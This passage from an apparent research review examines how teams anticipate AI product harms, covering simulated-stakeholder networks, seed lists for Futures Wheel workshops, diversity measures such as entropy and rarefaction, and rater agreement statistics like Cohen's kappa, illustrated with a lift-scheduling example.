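The tenant has as many links as the engineer, but the carer can reach the other three stakeholders only through the tenant. Suppose the engineer and the dispatcher both raise "missed faults", and only the tenant raises "stuck at home". Counting direct links ranks "missed faults" first, by four points to two, while betweenness ranks "stuck at home" first, by three to zero.

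A risk that only the carer raises also scores zero, even though she has to carry the shopping up six floors. So does anyone at the start or end of a chain of arrows, because no route passes through them. Indirect stakeholders may often be in that position, so a team using this ranking should read the bottom of the list as well as the top.

### Comparing the network with practitioners

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a companion chatbot. For comparison, they used 244 risks that 45 practitioners had listed in eight of Govers and colleagues' workshops. Zhou and colleagues describe these workshops as starting from a blank slate, but Govers and colleagues ran only five chatbot workshops without AI, so some of the practitioners probably had help from AI.

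Five raters scored the practitioners' risks. The researchers then looked for matching risks in the output of the network and of simpler methods, and found matches for 108 of the 244. They based their evaluation on these matches, with all scores converted to a five-point scale. The network versions below all rank risks by betweenness:

| Method | Novelty | Other qualities combined |
|---|---|---|
| One model with one prompt | 2.32 | 3.29 |
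| Several simulated stakeholders, no set network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Small-world network, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Small-world network, 30 fixed roles | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Random network, snowballing from five roles | 3.22 | 3.78 |
| Small-world network, snowballing from five roles | 3.48 | 3.99 |

The full method scored 1.16 points higher for novelty than a single model and 0.50 higher than simulated stakeholders without a set network. The raters scored novelty from 1 to 3, and on that scale the differences are only about 0.6 and 0.25. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether chance could explain these differences.

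Most of the gain came from finding more stakeholders. With five fixed roles, the network did barely better than a single prompt. Snowballing from those same roles added 1.12 points, while using small-world links instead of random ones added 0.26. A team without the software could probably get much of the benefit by listing stakeholders and asking who else each one would mention.

A more serious problem with the scoring is that it counted a risk only if a practitioner had also thought of it, so it left out any risk that only the network produced. Those are the risks a team would most want from a seed list, and nobody knows whether they were good or absurd. The risk with the highest novelty score was a simulated parent's warning that people might rely on the chatbot too much and neglect real relationships. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had described this harm, and it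 is a predictable worry about a companion chatbot.

### Starting teams from different lists

The researchers next tested whether the network's list helped people think of risks themselves. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, and put them in 11 teams of three or four. Five randomly chosen teams read a list of the practitioners' risks, and the other six read the network's list. Every team then made a Futures Wheel for the companion chatbot.

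| Average risks per team | Practitioners' list | Network's list |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| System failures and limitations | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The gain was entirely in later consequences. Teams with the practitioners' list averaged one second-ring risk for each first-ring risk, and one third-ring risk for each second-ring risk. Teams with the network's list averaged 1.7 and only 0.8, respectively. These averages suggest that the network's list mainly made people think more widely at the second ring, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it made them think more deeply.

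Zhou and colleagues write that the practitioners' list helped teams find more risks only in privacy and security, but this does not fit their averages. Outside the four categories in the table, teams averaged 5.7 risks with the practitioners' list and 2.8 with the network's. Unless many of these risks fitted no category, the practitioners' list must have produced more risks in at least one other category. This was possibly malicious use, because the practitioners' list mentions hacking and scams, while the published version of the network's list has nothing similar.

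Teams seem to have followed the list they read. The practitioners' list has entries on data breaches and privacy, and the teams that read it came up with more privacy risks. The network's list has ten entries on technical weaknesses, such as missing the signs of a crisis or crashing under heavy use, and the teams that read it listed far more system failures. Some of these risks may be copied from the lists, since the researchers do not report how many repeated an entry. The abstract also mentions a gain in environmental risks, but the figures combine these with socioeconomic risks, and none of the network's published entries is about the environment.

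The lists were supposed to be equally long, and both published versions have 20 entries, although ellipses in the network's list may mean that some are missing. The lists differ more clearly in wording. Many of the practitioners' entries are fragments, such as "Possibilities of scams", while the network's entries more often describe an event and its result, such as users misunderstanding advice about medication and taking it incorrectly. Teams can more easily answer "what happens next?" when an entry already describes a sequence of events. Rewriting the practitioners' risks in the network's style before handing them out would have shown how much the wording mattered.

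Every team worked with a list, so the experiment can't show whether the network's list helped, the practitioners' list held people back, or both. The averages also depend on very few teams. If one of the six had listed 12 more risks, the average for those six would have risen by two. Zhou and colleagues call some of the increases significant but report no statistical tests, and nobody rated the quality of the teams' risks.

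The participants were users of chatbots, who know what it is like to confide in one. Engineers may react differently to the same list, especially if they doubt that the subject applies to their project. The product was also familiar, so the result may not carry over to specialised products like the kidney system in Govers and colleagues' workshops.

A team could avoid following a seed list too closely by writing its own list first, or by turning the entries into questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's ideas became more varied after a language model asked them questions, while the model's suggestions made ideas less varied in one experiment but not in another. For example, the entry "users might take medicine incorrectly" could become "what might somebody do after misunderstanding the chatbot?"

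### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A company may struggle to recruit clinicians, regulators and the people its product could hurt, especially before it has anything to show them. Simulated stakeholders cost little and are always available, and Fröhling and colleagues provide some evidence that they are useful. Experts who made Futures Wheels without AI for three of the products together listed 7 to 17 risks per product, while an average run of the simulation produced 27 for the toy and 47 for the griefbot. Seven specialists in relevant fields reviewed the simulated risks for these three products and judged about three-quarters of them to be real risks to society. Several specialists said that having a list spared them the "blank-page problem".

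But those seven people also added 19 risks the simulation had missed. One concerned what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether a school or the police would hear of it. Others included children grieving for a discontinued toy, and electronic waste, which filled part of the environmental gap. The simulated risks were more bureaucratic, with phrases like "regulatory fragmentation", and the specialists set some aside because they could apply to any AI.

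Specialists reviewed the lists, but nobody asked the people most likely to suffer the harms, such as children or recently bereaved relatives, so the 19 additions don't show how much affected people would have added. Both studies also come from overlapping teams at Nokia Bell Labs that built the simulations they tested. Outsiders need to check the favourable results, but the warnings are more persuasive because they come from the tools' own developers.

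Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that models exaggerate common patterns in their training data and lose rare ones, so the views of minorities disappear first. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes still made the nurse female. This was one test of a small, older model, but a simulated wheelchair user could go wrong in the same way, by repeating what people most often write about wheelchair users. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated stakeholders could become "algorithmic caricatures". They instructed their model to preserve minority views when it merged risks, but did not test whether it did.

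A model simulating a tenant could easily suggest a broken lift as a possible problem. It would not have the information that the building's other lift has a step in front of it, or that the employee who depends on the accessible lift stopped complaining last year because nobody replied. Better models will also lack this information unless somebody provides it, and the quickest way to get it is to ask the employee.

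Real stakeholders may also have a right to be asked, even if software can predict their answers well. Zhou and colleagues say that companies must not give auditors or regulators simulated risks as a substitute for evidence from real stakeholders. They suggest using the simulation to decide whom to recruit. For example, if a simulated mental health advocate raises several severe risks, the company has a reason to pay for a real one.

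## Measuring breadth: counts, categories and spread

Zhou and colleagues' teams listed an average of 21 risks with one seed list and 16 with the other. The longer lists may be better, but they could also repeat the same few worries in different words. Researchers therefore also measure breadth, meaning how many categories of harm a list covers and how evenly its risks are spread across them. They use several measures, which can rank the same two lists differently.

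Suppose two engineers list the harms of the lift scheduler, in a building where tenants operate the lifts with personal key cards. One engineer writes list A, which has ten harms:

| Harm in list A | Category | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| A manager checks when staff arrive | Privacy | Monitoring |
| A landlord tracks how often a tenant goes out | Privacy | Monitoring |
| A hacker publishes the trip records | Privacy | Leak |
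| An engineer shows the records to a friend | Privacy | Leak |
| Trips to the clinic's floor reveal who is a patient | Privacy | Inference |
| A drop in trips reveals that a tenant is ill | Privacy | Inference |
| The company sells the records to advertisers | Privacy | Resale |
| Nobody tells tenants that the lifts record them | Privacy | No consent |
| A wheelchair user cannot reach the upper floors | Lost service | Lost access |
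| A top-floor café loses customers | Lost money | Lost trade |

The other engineer writes list B, which has only six harms, each in a different category. A burglar learns from the records when a flat is empty (privacy); a wheelchair user cannot reach the upper floors (lost service); the café loses customers (lost money); a carer has to carry shopping upstairs (extra labour); a passenger trips because the lift stops short of the landing (injury); and landlords fit fewer accessible lifts in new buildings (inequality).

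### Counting harms

A has the higher raw count, ten to six. A raw count is easy to understand and needs no taxonomy, but it rises whenever somebody splits one harm into two or restates it. Nahar and colleagues reported the number of harms in their experiment on stories but did not find it very meaningful, because participants might repeat similar harms.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one harm. In AHA!, a completed vignette could describe several kinds of harm, and Buçinca and colleagues counted it once in each broad category that applied. This is probably why their comparison of categories has 4,382 entries from 4,113 completions.

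Counts within a category have a similar problem, since they tend to rise with the length of the whole list. Zhou and colleagues highlight human–computer interaction risks as an area where their network's seed list helped. But these risks made up 38% of the shorter lists and 39% of the longer ones, so their number rose roughly in proportion to the total. The share of socioeconomic and environmental risks did rise, from 15% to 27%.

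Merging duplicates before counting removes plain repetition. Diehl and Stroebe's comparisons of brainstorming groups depended on this step, because four people working separately often write down the same idea. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult. One assessor might merge the hacker and the indiscreet engineer in list A, since both leak the records, and count nine harms. Another might keep them apart because they need different safeguards, and count ten.

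Software can apply a fixed rule instead. It turns each entry into an embedding and merges two entries if their cosine similarity reaches a threshold:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|) ≥ τ

Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings, and τ is the threshold. Zhou and colleagues used this rule to merge similar stakeholders. With a low threshold, the software merges harms that differ in an important detail, and with a high one it counts rewordings of the same harm separately. A team that uses the rule should read some of the pairs just above and below the threshold before trusting the count.

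### Counting categories

The number of distinct categories is

S = the number of categories with at least one harm

List A covers three categories and list B covers six, so B scores higher. A's last seven privacy harms add nothing to its score, although a team designing the key-card system would want to read them. A vague entry also counts as much as a detailed one, so somebody could match A's score in under a minute by writing "privacy issues", "money issues" and "injury issues".

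Counting distinct subcategories restores some of the detail. List A now scores seven and B still scores six, so A is ahead again. But more subcategories mean more borderline cases, and a few disputed decisions can change the result, as in Zhao and colleagues' healthcare study.

Nahar and colleagues also counted categories that were new compared with the person's own earlier list:

new categories = |C₂ \ C₁|

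C₁ and C₂ are the sets of categories in the first and second lists, and C₂ \ C₁ is the set of categories that appear only in the second. If an engineer first names privacy and lost service, and later names privacy, injury and lost money, the second list adds two categories. This measure can test whether a prompt moves people away from their usual concerns. Because it favours people whose first list was short, as in the sticky stories experiment, researchers should also report the total number of different categories across both lists, |C₁| + |C₂ \ C₁|.

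People can also name new categories of harm because the question has changed. Nahar and colleagues' two tasks covered different fairness goals, so the form itself prompted different harms. This effect was probably small, because people given ordinary stories had the same change of goals and added few categories.

AHA!'s measure counts subcategories separately for each stakeholder and then takes the average:

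average per stakeholder = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₖ|) / K

In this formula, each C is the set of subcategories found for one of the K stakeholders. Buçinca and colleagues chose the formula because the same kind of harm can have very different consequences for different people. For example, a wrong diagnosis that damages one doctor's reputation is less serious than one that damages the reputation of the whole medical profession.

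Counting a subcategory once for each stakeholder, instead of once overall, makes the total much larger. For loan applications, Buçinca and colleagues list 22 subcategories. With 11 stakeholders and an average of 13.7 subcategories each, the same output contains about 151 pairs of stakeholder and subcategory. Some pairs are different problems, but others may be one general complaint that the model or the crowd repeated for every stakeholder. Vague answers had their own subcategory, so they seem to have added to the score too.

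Buçinca and colleagues call their measure a lower bound on diversity because it counts different harms in the same subcategory, such as losing unemployment benefits and receiving too low a salary, only once for a given stakeholder. But it counts the same subcategory again for each additional stakeholder, so it can also overstate how many different problems a list contains.

### Evenness over categories

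Eight of A's ten harms concern privacy, which a count of categories doesn't show. Shannon entropy takes these proportions into account:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of the list's harms in each category, and ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero if every harm falls in one category, and reaches its maximum, ln S, if the harms are spread evenly over all S categories. For the two lists:

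- **List A:** H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64
- **List B:** H = −6 × (1/6) ln(1/6) = 1.79

These figures are easier to interpret as an effective number of categories, exp(H), which is the number of evenly used categories that would give the same entropy. The effective number is 1.9 for list A and 6 for list B.

Entropy depends on the base of the logarithm. Zhao and colleagues don't state theirs, but their counts reproduce the published values only with base 2, so the effective number is 2 to the power H. Using exp(H) by mistake would give the group without stories about ten effective categories, when it had named only seven. Dividing entropy by its maximum gives a separate measure of evenness, from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on the base:

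| Zhao and colleagues' groups | No stories | Stories only | Stories and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Effective number of types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Evenness (entropy divided by its maximum) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The groups with stories spread their answers only slightly more evenly. Entropy rose mainly because they named more types of harm.

Zhao and colleagues calculated entropy for each group's pooled answers. Pooling makes sense when individuals write only a few harms each, but it doesn't show how broadly each person thought. Fifteen people who each named one harm, all in different categories, would produce a perfectly even list, and so would 15 people who each named one harm in every category. A company that wants every engineer to think broadly would also need to look at the individual lists.

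An even spread across categories is also not always desirable. AHA!'s completions for hiring and loans mostly described lost resources and opportunities, as one would expect from systems that decide who gets jobs and money. Giving every category equal space might mean padding the minor ones.

Deleting harms can even raise a list's entropy. If the first engineer kept just one privacy harm, list A would shrink from ten entries to three, but its effective number of categories would rise from 1.9 to 3. Researchers should therefore always report the number of harms alongside entropy.

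### Average distance between embeddings

The diversity score that Terwiesch and colleagues used for product ideas avoids categories altogether. Applied to harms, it is the average distance between all pairs of embeddings:

D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The sum covers every pair of harms once, and N is the number of harms. Suppose two harms are 0.2 apart if they are in the same category and 0.8 apart if they are not. List A has 45 pairs, 28 of which join two privacy harms, so its average distance is 0.43. List B has no two harms in the same category, so its average is 0.8. As with entropy, deleting seven of A's privacy harms would raise its score, here to 0.8.

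Nahar and colleagues used this kind of measure on their generated stories, but not on the harms that participants wrote. Sticky stories had an average distance of 0.156, which is 59% higher than the 0.098 for ordinary ones. The 5.8% gain that Nahar and colleagues report is the difference between the two scores in percentage points. They embedded only the stories' titles. Two stories about the same harm could have very different titles, and a short title can leave out the detail that makes a story unusual.

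Distances depend on the embedding model and the kind of text, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable. The business students' product ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study scored 0.773, but this doesn't show that they were five times as varied as the sticky stories. An absurd entry can also raise the average distance, because a harm unrelated to lifts will be far from all the others. Embedding distance is most useful for comparing large sets of similar texts from the same task, which would take people a long time to sort.

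### How the taxonomy changes the result

Everything that uses categories depends on where somebody drew the lines between them. The table of list A's harms has a coarse scheme in its second column and a finer one in its third. The engineer's ideas are the same under both, but the scores are not:

| | A, coarse scheme | A, fine scheme | B, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories | 3 | 7 | 6 |
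| Effective number | 1.9 | 6.6 | 6.0 |

B is broader than A under the coarse scheme but narrower under the fine one. Neither scheme is wrong, since a privacy lawyer would want to separate monitoring from resale, while a manager deciding which departments to consult might need only "privacy". But a researcher who chose the scheme after seeing the lists could pick the one that gave the result they wanted, so it is better to fix the scheme in advance and report results at both levels.

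The same thing happens with real answers. Zhao and colleagues' panel group named more than twice as many types of harm as the group without stories, but when the answers are sorted into Shelby and colleagues' five broad themes, the panel group covered all five and the other group covered four. The effective number was still higher for the panel group, at 4.3 compared with 2.4. The panel group's answers were therefore broader under either scheme, but the gap looks much smaller with the broad themes.

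A separate problem arises when researchers use the same taxonomy to prompt people and to score them. If a form lists ten kinds of harm and the score counts how many people mention, anyone who writes a line under each heading gets full marks, even if they understand the product no better than before. AHA!'s vignettes steered answers in this way whenever they named a type of harm.

Nahar and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of this problem. The harm types used to write the sticky stories came partly from AHA!'s taxonomy, which the researchers also used to score the answers. The ordinary stories did not start from these types. Sticky stories were therefore more likely to mention harms that fell into different scoring categories, and some of the new categories may reflect this advantage. Sorting the answers again with a taxonomy that was not used to write the stories would show how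 many.

A second taxonomy can also help when the first has no category for an unusual harm, which then goes under "other" with everything else that didn't fit. Ten unrelated surprises would then count as one category. Researchers can also reduce this risk by building categories from the answers themselves, as Buçinca and colleagues did, or by separately reading the answers under "other", which may be the most interesting data in a study of unexpected harms.

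### Fluency, flexibility and originality

Psychologists who study creativity have dealt with similar problems for decades. In a common test, people have a few minutes to think of uses for a brick. Researchers score the answers in three ways:

- **Fluency** is the number of uses.
- **Flexibility** is the number of different categories they fall into.
- **Originality** is how rare the uses are among everyone who took the test.

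Somebody who suggests using a brick to build a wall, a house and a garage scores three for fluency but only one for flexibility. Grinding the brick into red pigment would probably score well for originality.

A simple originality score for a harm is 1 − m/M, where M is the number of participants and *m* is the number who named the harm. If three out of 60 engineers think of landlords fitting fewer accessible lifts, that harm scores 0.95. This score differs from the novelty ratings in several of the studies, where judges decide how imaginative a harm seems. A harm may also score highly because it makes no sense and so few people name it.

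Keeping the scores separate is useful because a method can improve one without improving the others. In Govers and colleagues' chatbot workshops, AI lengthened the lists of risks but did not make the risks more novel. The healthcare panel added many types of harm but little to the total number of harms. Combining these results into a single "creativity" score would hide this difference.

Scores for the number of ideas, the number of categories and rarity are not independent. Each extra idea may fall into a new category or be rare, so people with long lists tend to score well on all three. Researchers who want to know whether a method makes people think more broadly, and not just for longer, have to account for list length.

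### Comparing lists of unequal length

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they compare the number of species in two forests after catching more insects in one of them. Their solution, **rarefaction**, is to work out how many species they would expect to see in random samples of equal size. For harms, the expected number of categories in a random draw of *n* from a list of N is

E(Sₙ) = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

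Nᵢ is the number of harms in category *i*, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from N. The fraction is the probability that the draw misses the category, so one minus the fraction is the probability of including it. Adding these probabilities over all categories gives the expected number of categories in the draw.

Drawing three harms from list A can be done in C(10, 3) = 120 ways. Eight of the ten harms are about privacy, so every draw includes at least one of them. Lost service is missing from 84 of the 120 draws, so the probability that it appears is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, and the probability is the same for lost money. A draw therefore covers 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6 categories on average.

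Three items can be drawn from list B in C(6, 3) = 20 ways, and ten of those draws miss any given category. Each category therefore has a 0.5 probability of appearing in a draw, and the expected number of categories covered is 6 × 0.5 = 3. At equal length, B covers nearly twice as many categories as A.

Researchers often set the size of the draw to the length of the shorter list, because a smaller draw would discard more information. With a draw of six, A is expected to cover 2.2 categories and B covers all six. Under the fine scheme, A's lead of seven subcategories to six came from its extra entries, and with a draw of six its expected number falls to 5.0.

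Rarefaction sometimes makes little difference. If Zhao and colleagues' two longer lists are cut to 62 harms, the length of the shortest, the expected number of types falls from 10 to 9.9 for the group that only read stories and from 17 to 16.6 for the group with the panel. These groups' greater breadth therefore has little to do with the length of their lists. Rarefaction could matter much more for AHA!'s combined list from the crowd and GPT-3. Drawing half of its completions at random for each stakeholder would show how much of the gain remained.

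Rarefaction ignores the order in which harms were listed. People usually write obvious harms first, so a random sample from a long list contains more unusual harms than the same person would have listed in a shorter session. Where the order is known, researchers can also compare the first six entries of each list. Rarefaction uses the same categories as the other counts, so it cannot correct for badly chosen ones.

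### Measures used in the main studies

A dash means that the study's main comparison did not use a measure of that kind.

| Study | Number | Categories and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Stroebe (group brainstorming) | Ideas after merging duplicates | – |
| Buçinca and colleagues (AHA!) | Completions | Share in each category; distinct subcategories per stakeholder |
| Wang and colleagues (Farsight) | Harms per person | – |
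| Wu and colleagues (AI LEGO) | Harms per reviewer | – |
| Pang and colleagues (BLIP) | New consequences per person | Distinct aspects of life |
| Nahar and colleagues (sticky stories) | Harms per person | Distinct categories and subcategories; those new since the first list; embedding distance, for the stories only |
| Zhao and colleagues (healthcare stories) | Harms per group | Distinct types; Shannon entropy |
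| Govers and colleagues (AI in workshops) | Benefits, risks and mitigations | – |
| Terwiesch and colleagues (product ideas) | – | Embedding distance |
| Fröhling and colleagues (simulated Futures Wheels) | Risks per run; different risks across runs | Share under each theme |
| Zhou and colleagues (simulated stakeholders) | Risks per team and per ring | Risks in each category |

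## Measuring depth and quality: consequences, severity, likelihood and novelty

In a tally of harms or categories, "some people may get worse service" counts the same as an entry that explains which person, which lift and why. To distinguish such entries, researchers can measure depth (the amount of detail in an entry or category) or have people rate each harm on qualities such as severity and likelihood. Researchers can mostly count depth from the text, but ratings depend on who gives them, and raters in the main studies often disagreed.

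### One harm at three levels of detail

| Version | Who is harmed | Links from cause to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some people may get worse service. | Nobody in particular | 0 |
| An employee who uses a wheelchair can't reach his office because the lift is out of order. | An identifiable person | 1 |
| The model ranks lifts by trips, so the accessible lift waits longest for repairs and breaks down. An employee who uses a wheelchair can't reach his office, loses pay and looks for a job elsewhere. | An identifiable person | 5 |

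The first version gives the team nothing to test. The third is the most useful because the team could interrupt the chain of events at several points by changing the ranking, setting a deadline for repairing accessible lifts, or letting the employee work from home on full pay.

Writers can lengthen a chain of consequences by splitting one step into two, as they can with harms in a list. A sensible rule is to count a step only if the team could do something different at that point.

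Depth within a category is easier to count. In the key-card example, list A had eight privacy harms in five subcategories and list B had one privacy harm in one subcategory, so A is five times as deep on privacy. The first engineer now gets credit for the entries that added nothing to the count of categories.

The main studies measured depth only roughly. Zhou and colleagues counted risks in each ring of the Futures Wheel. For Farsight, Wang and colleagues counted the people who considered "cascading harms", but their definition also covers harms that occur when the product works as expected, such as students using a summariser to cheat. Such harms are useful to consider, but they don't make a chain of consequences longer. The Farsight study also asked for specific entries by giving participants separate columns for who would be harmed and how, but one participant wrote "Economic loss" in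 the column for who would be harmed.

Examining harms in depth also takes time that a person could spend on other categories. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that greater breadth can reduce depth, and their sticky stories experiment measured only breadth.

### Rating scales

The most detailed set of scales comes from Zhou and colleagues:

| Quality | What raters judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether the harm could realistically arise from this use | 1–5 |
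| Likelihood | How probable it is | 1–7 |
| Severity | How serious the harm and its later effects would be | 1–5 |
| Uniqueness | Whether it is specific to this use or applies to AI in general | 1–3 |
| Novelty | Whether it is imaginative or could come from a checklist | 1–3 |
| Usability | Whether the description is clear and practical | 1–5 |

Farsight's raters used only two scales, rating from 1 to 4 how strongly they agreed that a harm was likely to happen to the stakeholder and that it would affect the stakeholder severely.

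Such numbers rank harms but don't show how much worse one is than another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out that people may agree that losing money is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, but disagree about by how much. An average assumes the steps between ratings are all equal. Reporting the share of harms rated 3 or higher avoids that assumption.

Fixed reference points can help raters use a scale the same way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level severity scale. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They admit that the reference points may not match: a permanent authoritarian regime could be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale is also far too coarse for a single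 product, since an employee trapped for hours but unhurt would score near the bottom.

Their experts spread probabilities over all five levels instead of having to choose one. This would suit the lift scheduler, because a neglected lift will often make people late, occasionally trap them and very rarely kill them. If raters must give one number for severity, each has to decide which of these outcomes to rate, and two raters who know the same facts may choose differently.

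### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters each label the same 20 harms as severe or not severe:

| | B: severe | B: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: severe** | 8 | 4 |
| **A: not severe** | 2 | 6 |

They agree on 14 of the 20, or 0.70. But some of this agreement would occur even if they labelled the harms at random. A calls 60% of them severe and B calls 50% severe, so by chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

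κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

When a scale has more than two points, researchers often weight disagreements by size. Wang and colleagues used quadratic weights, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

Seven raters scored 895 different harms, with three raters assigned to each harm. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, though a caption in the same paper gives 0.11 and 0.10. For severity, kappa between individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.23, which is worse than chance, to 0.31. One harm was that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. Its three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. The average is 2.7 on both scales, which hides that one rater dismissed the harm and the other two took it seriously.

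Kappa can also understate how well raters agree when most ratings fall in one category. If two raters agree that 18 of 20 harms are not severe, and each calls a different one of the remaining two severe, they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly negative. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings of harmful model outputs, with low values on Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, and high values on Gwet's AC2, which is less affected by lopsided ratings. This may explain part of Farsight's result, because most of the likelihood ratings in its published sample are 3, but it doesn't explain why the same harm received scores of 1 and 4.

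In Wu and colleagues' study of AI LEGO, two authors rated the likelihood and severity of the harms. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.53 for likelihood and 0.30 for severity before they discussed their differences and agreed on final scores.

Their published guide to the final scores gives the lowest severity, 1, to a leak of users' data from a cloud platform, and the highest, 4, to an image generator that can't produce a company's logo on request. Wrongly identifying an innocent person as a gunman gets 3 to 4. Kappa would not reveal this kind of problem, because two people can agree completely on scores that most others would question.

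### What "no difference in severity" means

Neither Farsight nor AI LEGO had a significant effect on the severity of the harms people listed. Wang and colleagues conclude that people listed more harms while quality stayed the same, but agreement among raters was too low to support that conclusion.

A standard formula estimates how reliable an average of *k* raters is if single ratings have reliability *r*:

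reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.09 and three raters, the result is 0.23. If all the disagreement is noise, about three-quarters of the variation in the harms' average severity scores came from the raters rather than the harms. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 40 raters per harm. Averaging over all the harms a participant listed cancels some of the noise, but with only 14 participants per tool, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in severity.

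AI LEGO's results fit this explanation. The tool had a significant effect on likelihood, where the raters agreed fairly well, but no significant effect on severity, where they agreed less. One would expect these results if the tool had improved both, but also if it had improved only likelihood.

Researchers who want to claim that quality did not fall should decide in advance how large a fall would matter. They can then check whether the confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, rules out a fall of that size.

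### Noise, or different raters

If disagreement between raters is noise, better questions should reduce it. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a computer security study, eight people assessed threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of judging its severity directly, and a formula turned the answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters reached the same band 92% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and questions about an attack probably have more definite answers than questions about how bad it is to lose a job. The formula also builds in a judgement of what matters, which the raters never had to agree on. But a team could borrow the approach by asking how many people a harm would affect, for how long, and whether they could recover.

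Disagreement can also come from real differences between raters. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. Raters who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

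These traits accounted for only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to act in combination, compared with 27% for the content of the requests. Stronger evidence that people differed consistently, and not just through noise, comes from predicting individuals' ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given one person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average. When it was given everybody's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points.

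Some of those consistent differences may come from how each rater uses the scale. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, four raters' median scores ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). If raters differ only in this way, comparing each rating with that rater's own average would remove most of the disagreement. The raters also tended to give their highest scores to harms close to their own experience of disability, but because their rankings were so similar, this can have changed the order of the categories only slightly.

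Differences among experts can go deeper. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health, using a shared guide. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight factors. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer is most dangerous. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third emphasised culture. Hiring 40 psychiatrists instead of three would give a steadier average, but that average might not match any psychiatrist's view of good care.

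Wang and colleagues favour this second explanation for Farsight's low agreement. They suggest that the raters who took the journalist's reputation seriously may have known more about how journalists use such tools. That is possible, but their data can't distinguish differences in knowledge from carelessness. Asking the same raters to score some harms again a few weeks later would help, because noise would make raters contradict their own earlier scores, while stable differences between raters would persist.

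Several rounds of rating can also help to separate real disagreements from misunderstandings, which raters can correct once they see one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues showed their experts these reasons anonymously and let them revise their scores. Anonymity matters because a junior rater who discusses scores face to face may defer to senior colleagues.

For the lift scheduler, suppose a wheelchair user rates the severity of the neglected lift as 4 and two engineers each rate it as 2. The average is 2.7, but the team should record all three scores and who gave them, because only the wheelchair user knows what it is like to depend on that lift.

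### Why unexpected harms score badly

Some harms are unexpected because they are rare, so a method that finds them can lower a list's average likelihood rating. If a team has listed four common harms, each rated 4 out of 4 for likelihood, and a tool helps it add two rare but serious harms rated 1, the average falls from 4 to 3. The list has still improved, because it keeps the original four harms and lets the team prepare for two more. Researchers can avoid this problem by rating the added harms separately, or by counting how many harms reach a certain severity.

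Other harms are common, but few people have thought of them. For example, neglect of the accessible lift is almost certain under a ranking by trips, but a rater who has never noticed that the model treats use as a measure of need may still call it unlikely. A likelihood score therefore partly measures what the rater already knows, which is a serious problem in a study of overlooked harms.

Detail lowers likelihood too, as in the outer rings of a Futures Wheel. The third version of the lift harm contains everything in the second, plus a particular cause and two later consequences, so a rater who applies the scale correctly can't rate it as more likely. People often mistakenly find a detailed story more believable. To compare entries fairly, raters could score the likelihood of the first harm in each chain and treat the rest separately.

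Novelty scores are meant to credit risks that score low on likelihood. Zhou and colleagues therefore report novelty separately and combine the other five qualities into one score. In the small-world network, ranking risks by how many links each simulated stakeholder had gave the highest combined score (4.05), while ranking them by betweenness gave the highest novelty score (3.48, compared with 3.18 for ranking by links). A researcher who looked only at the combined score would have chosen the list whose risks were less novel.

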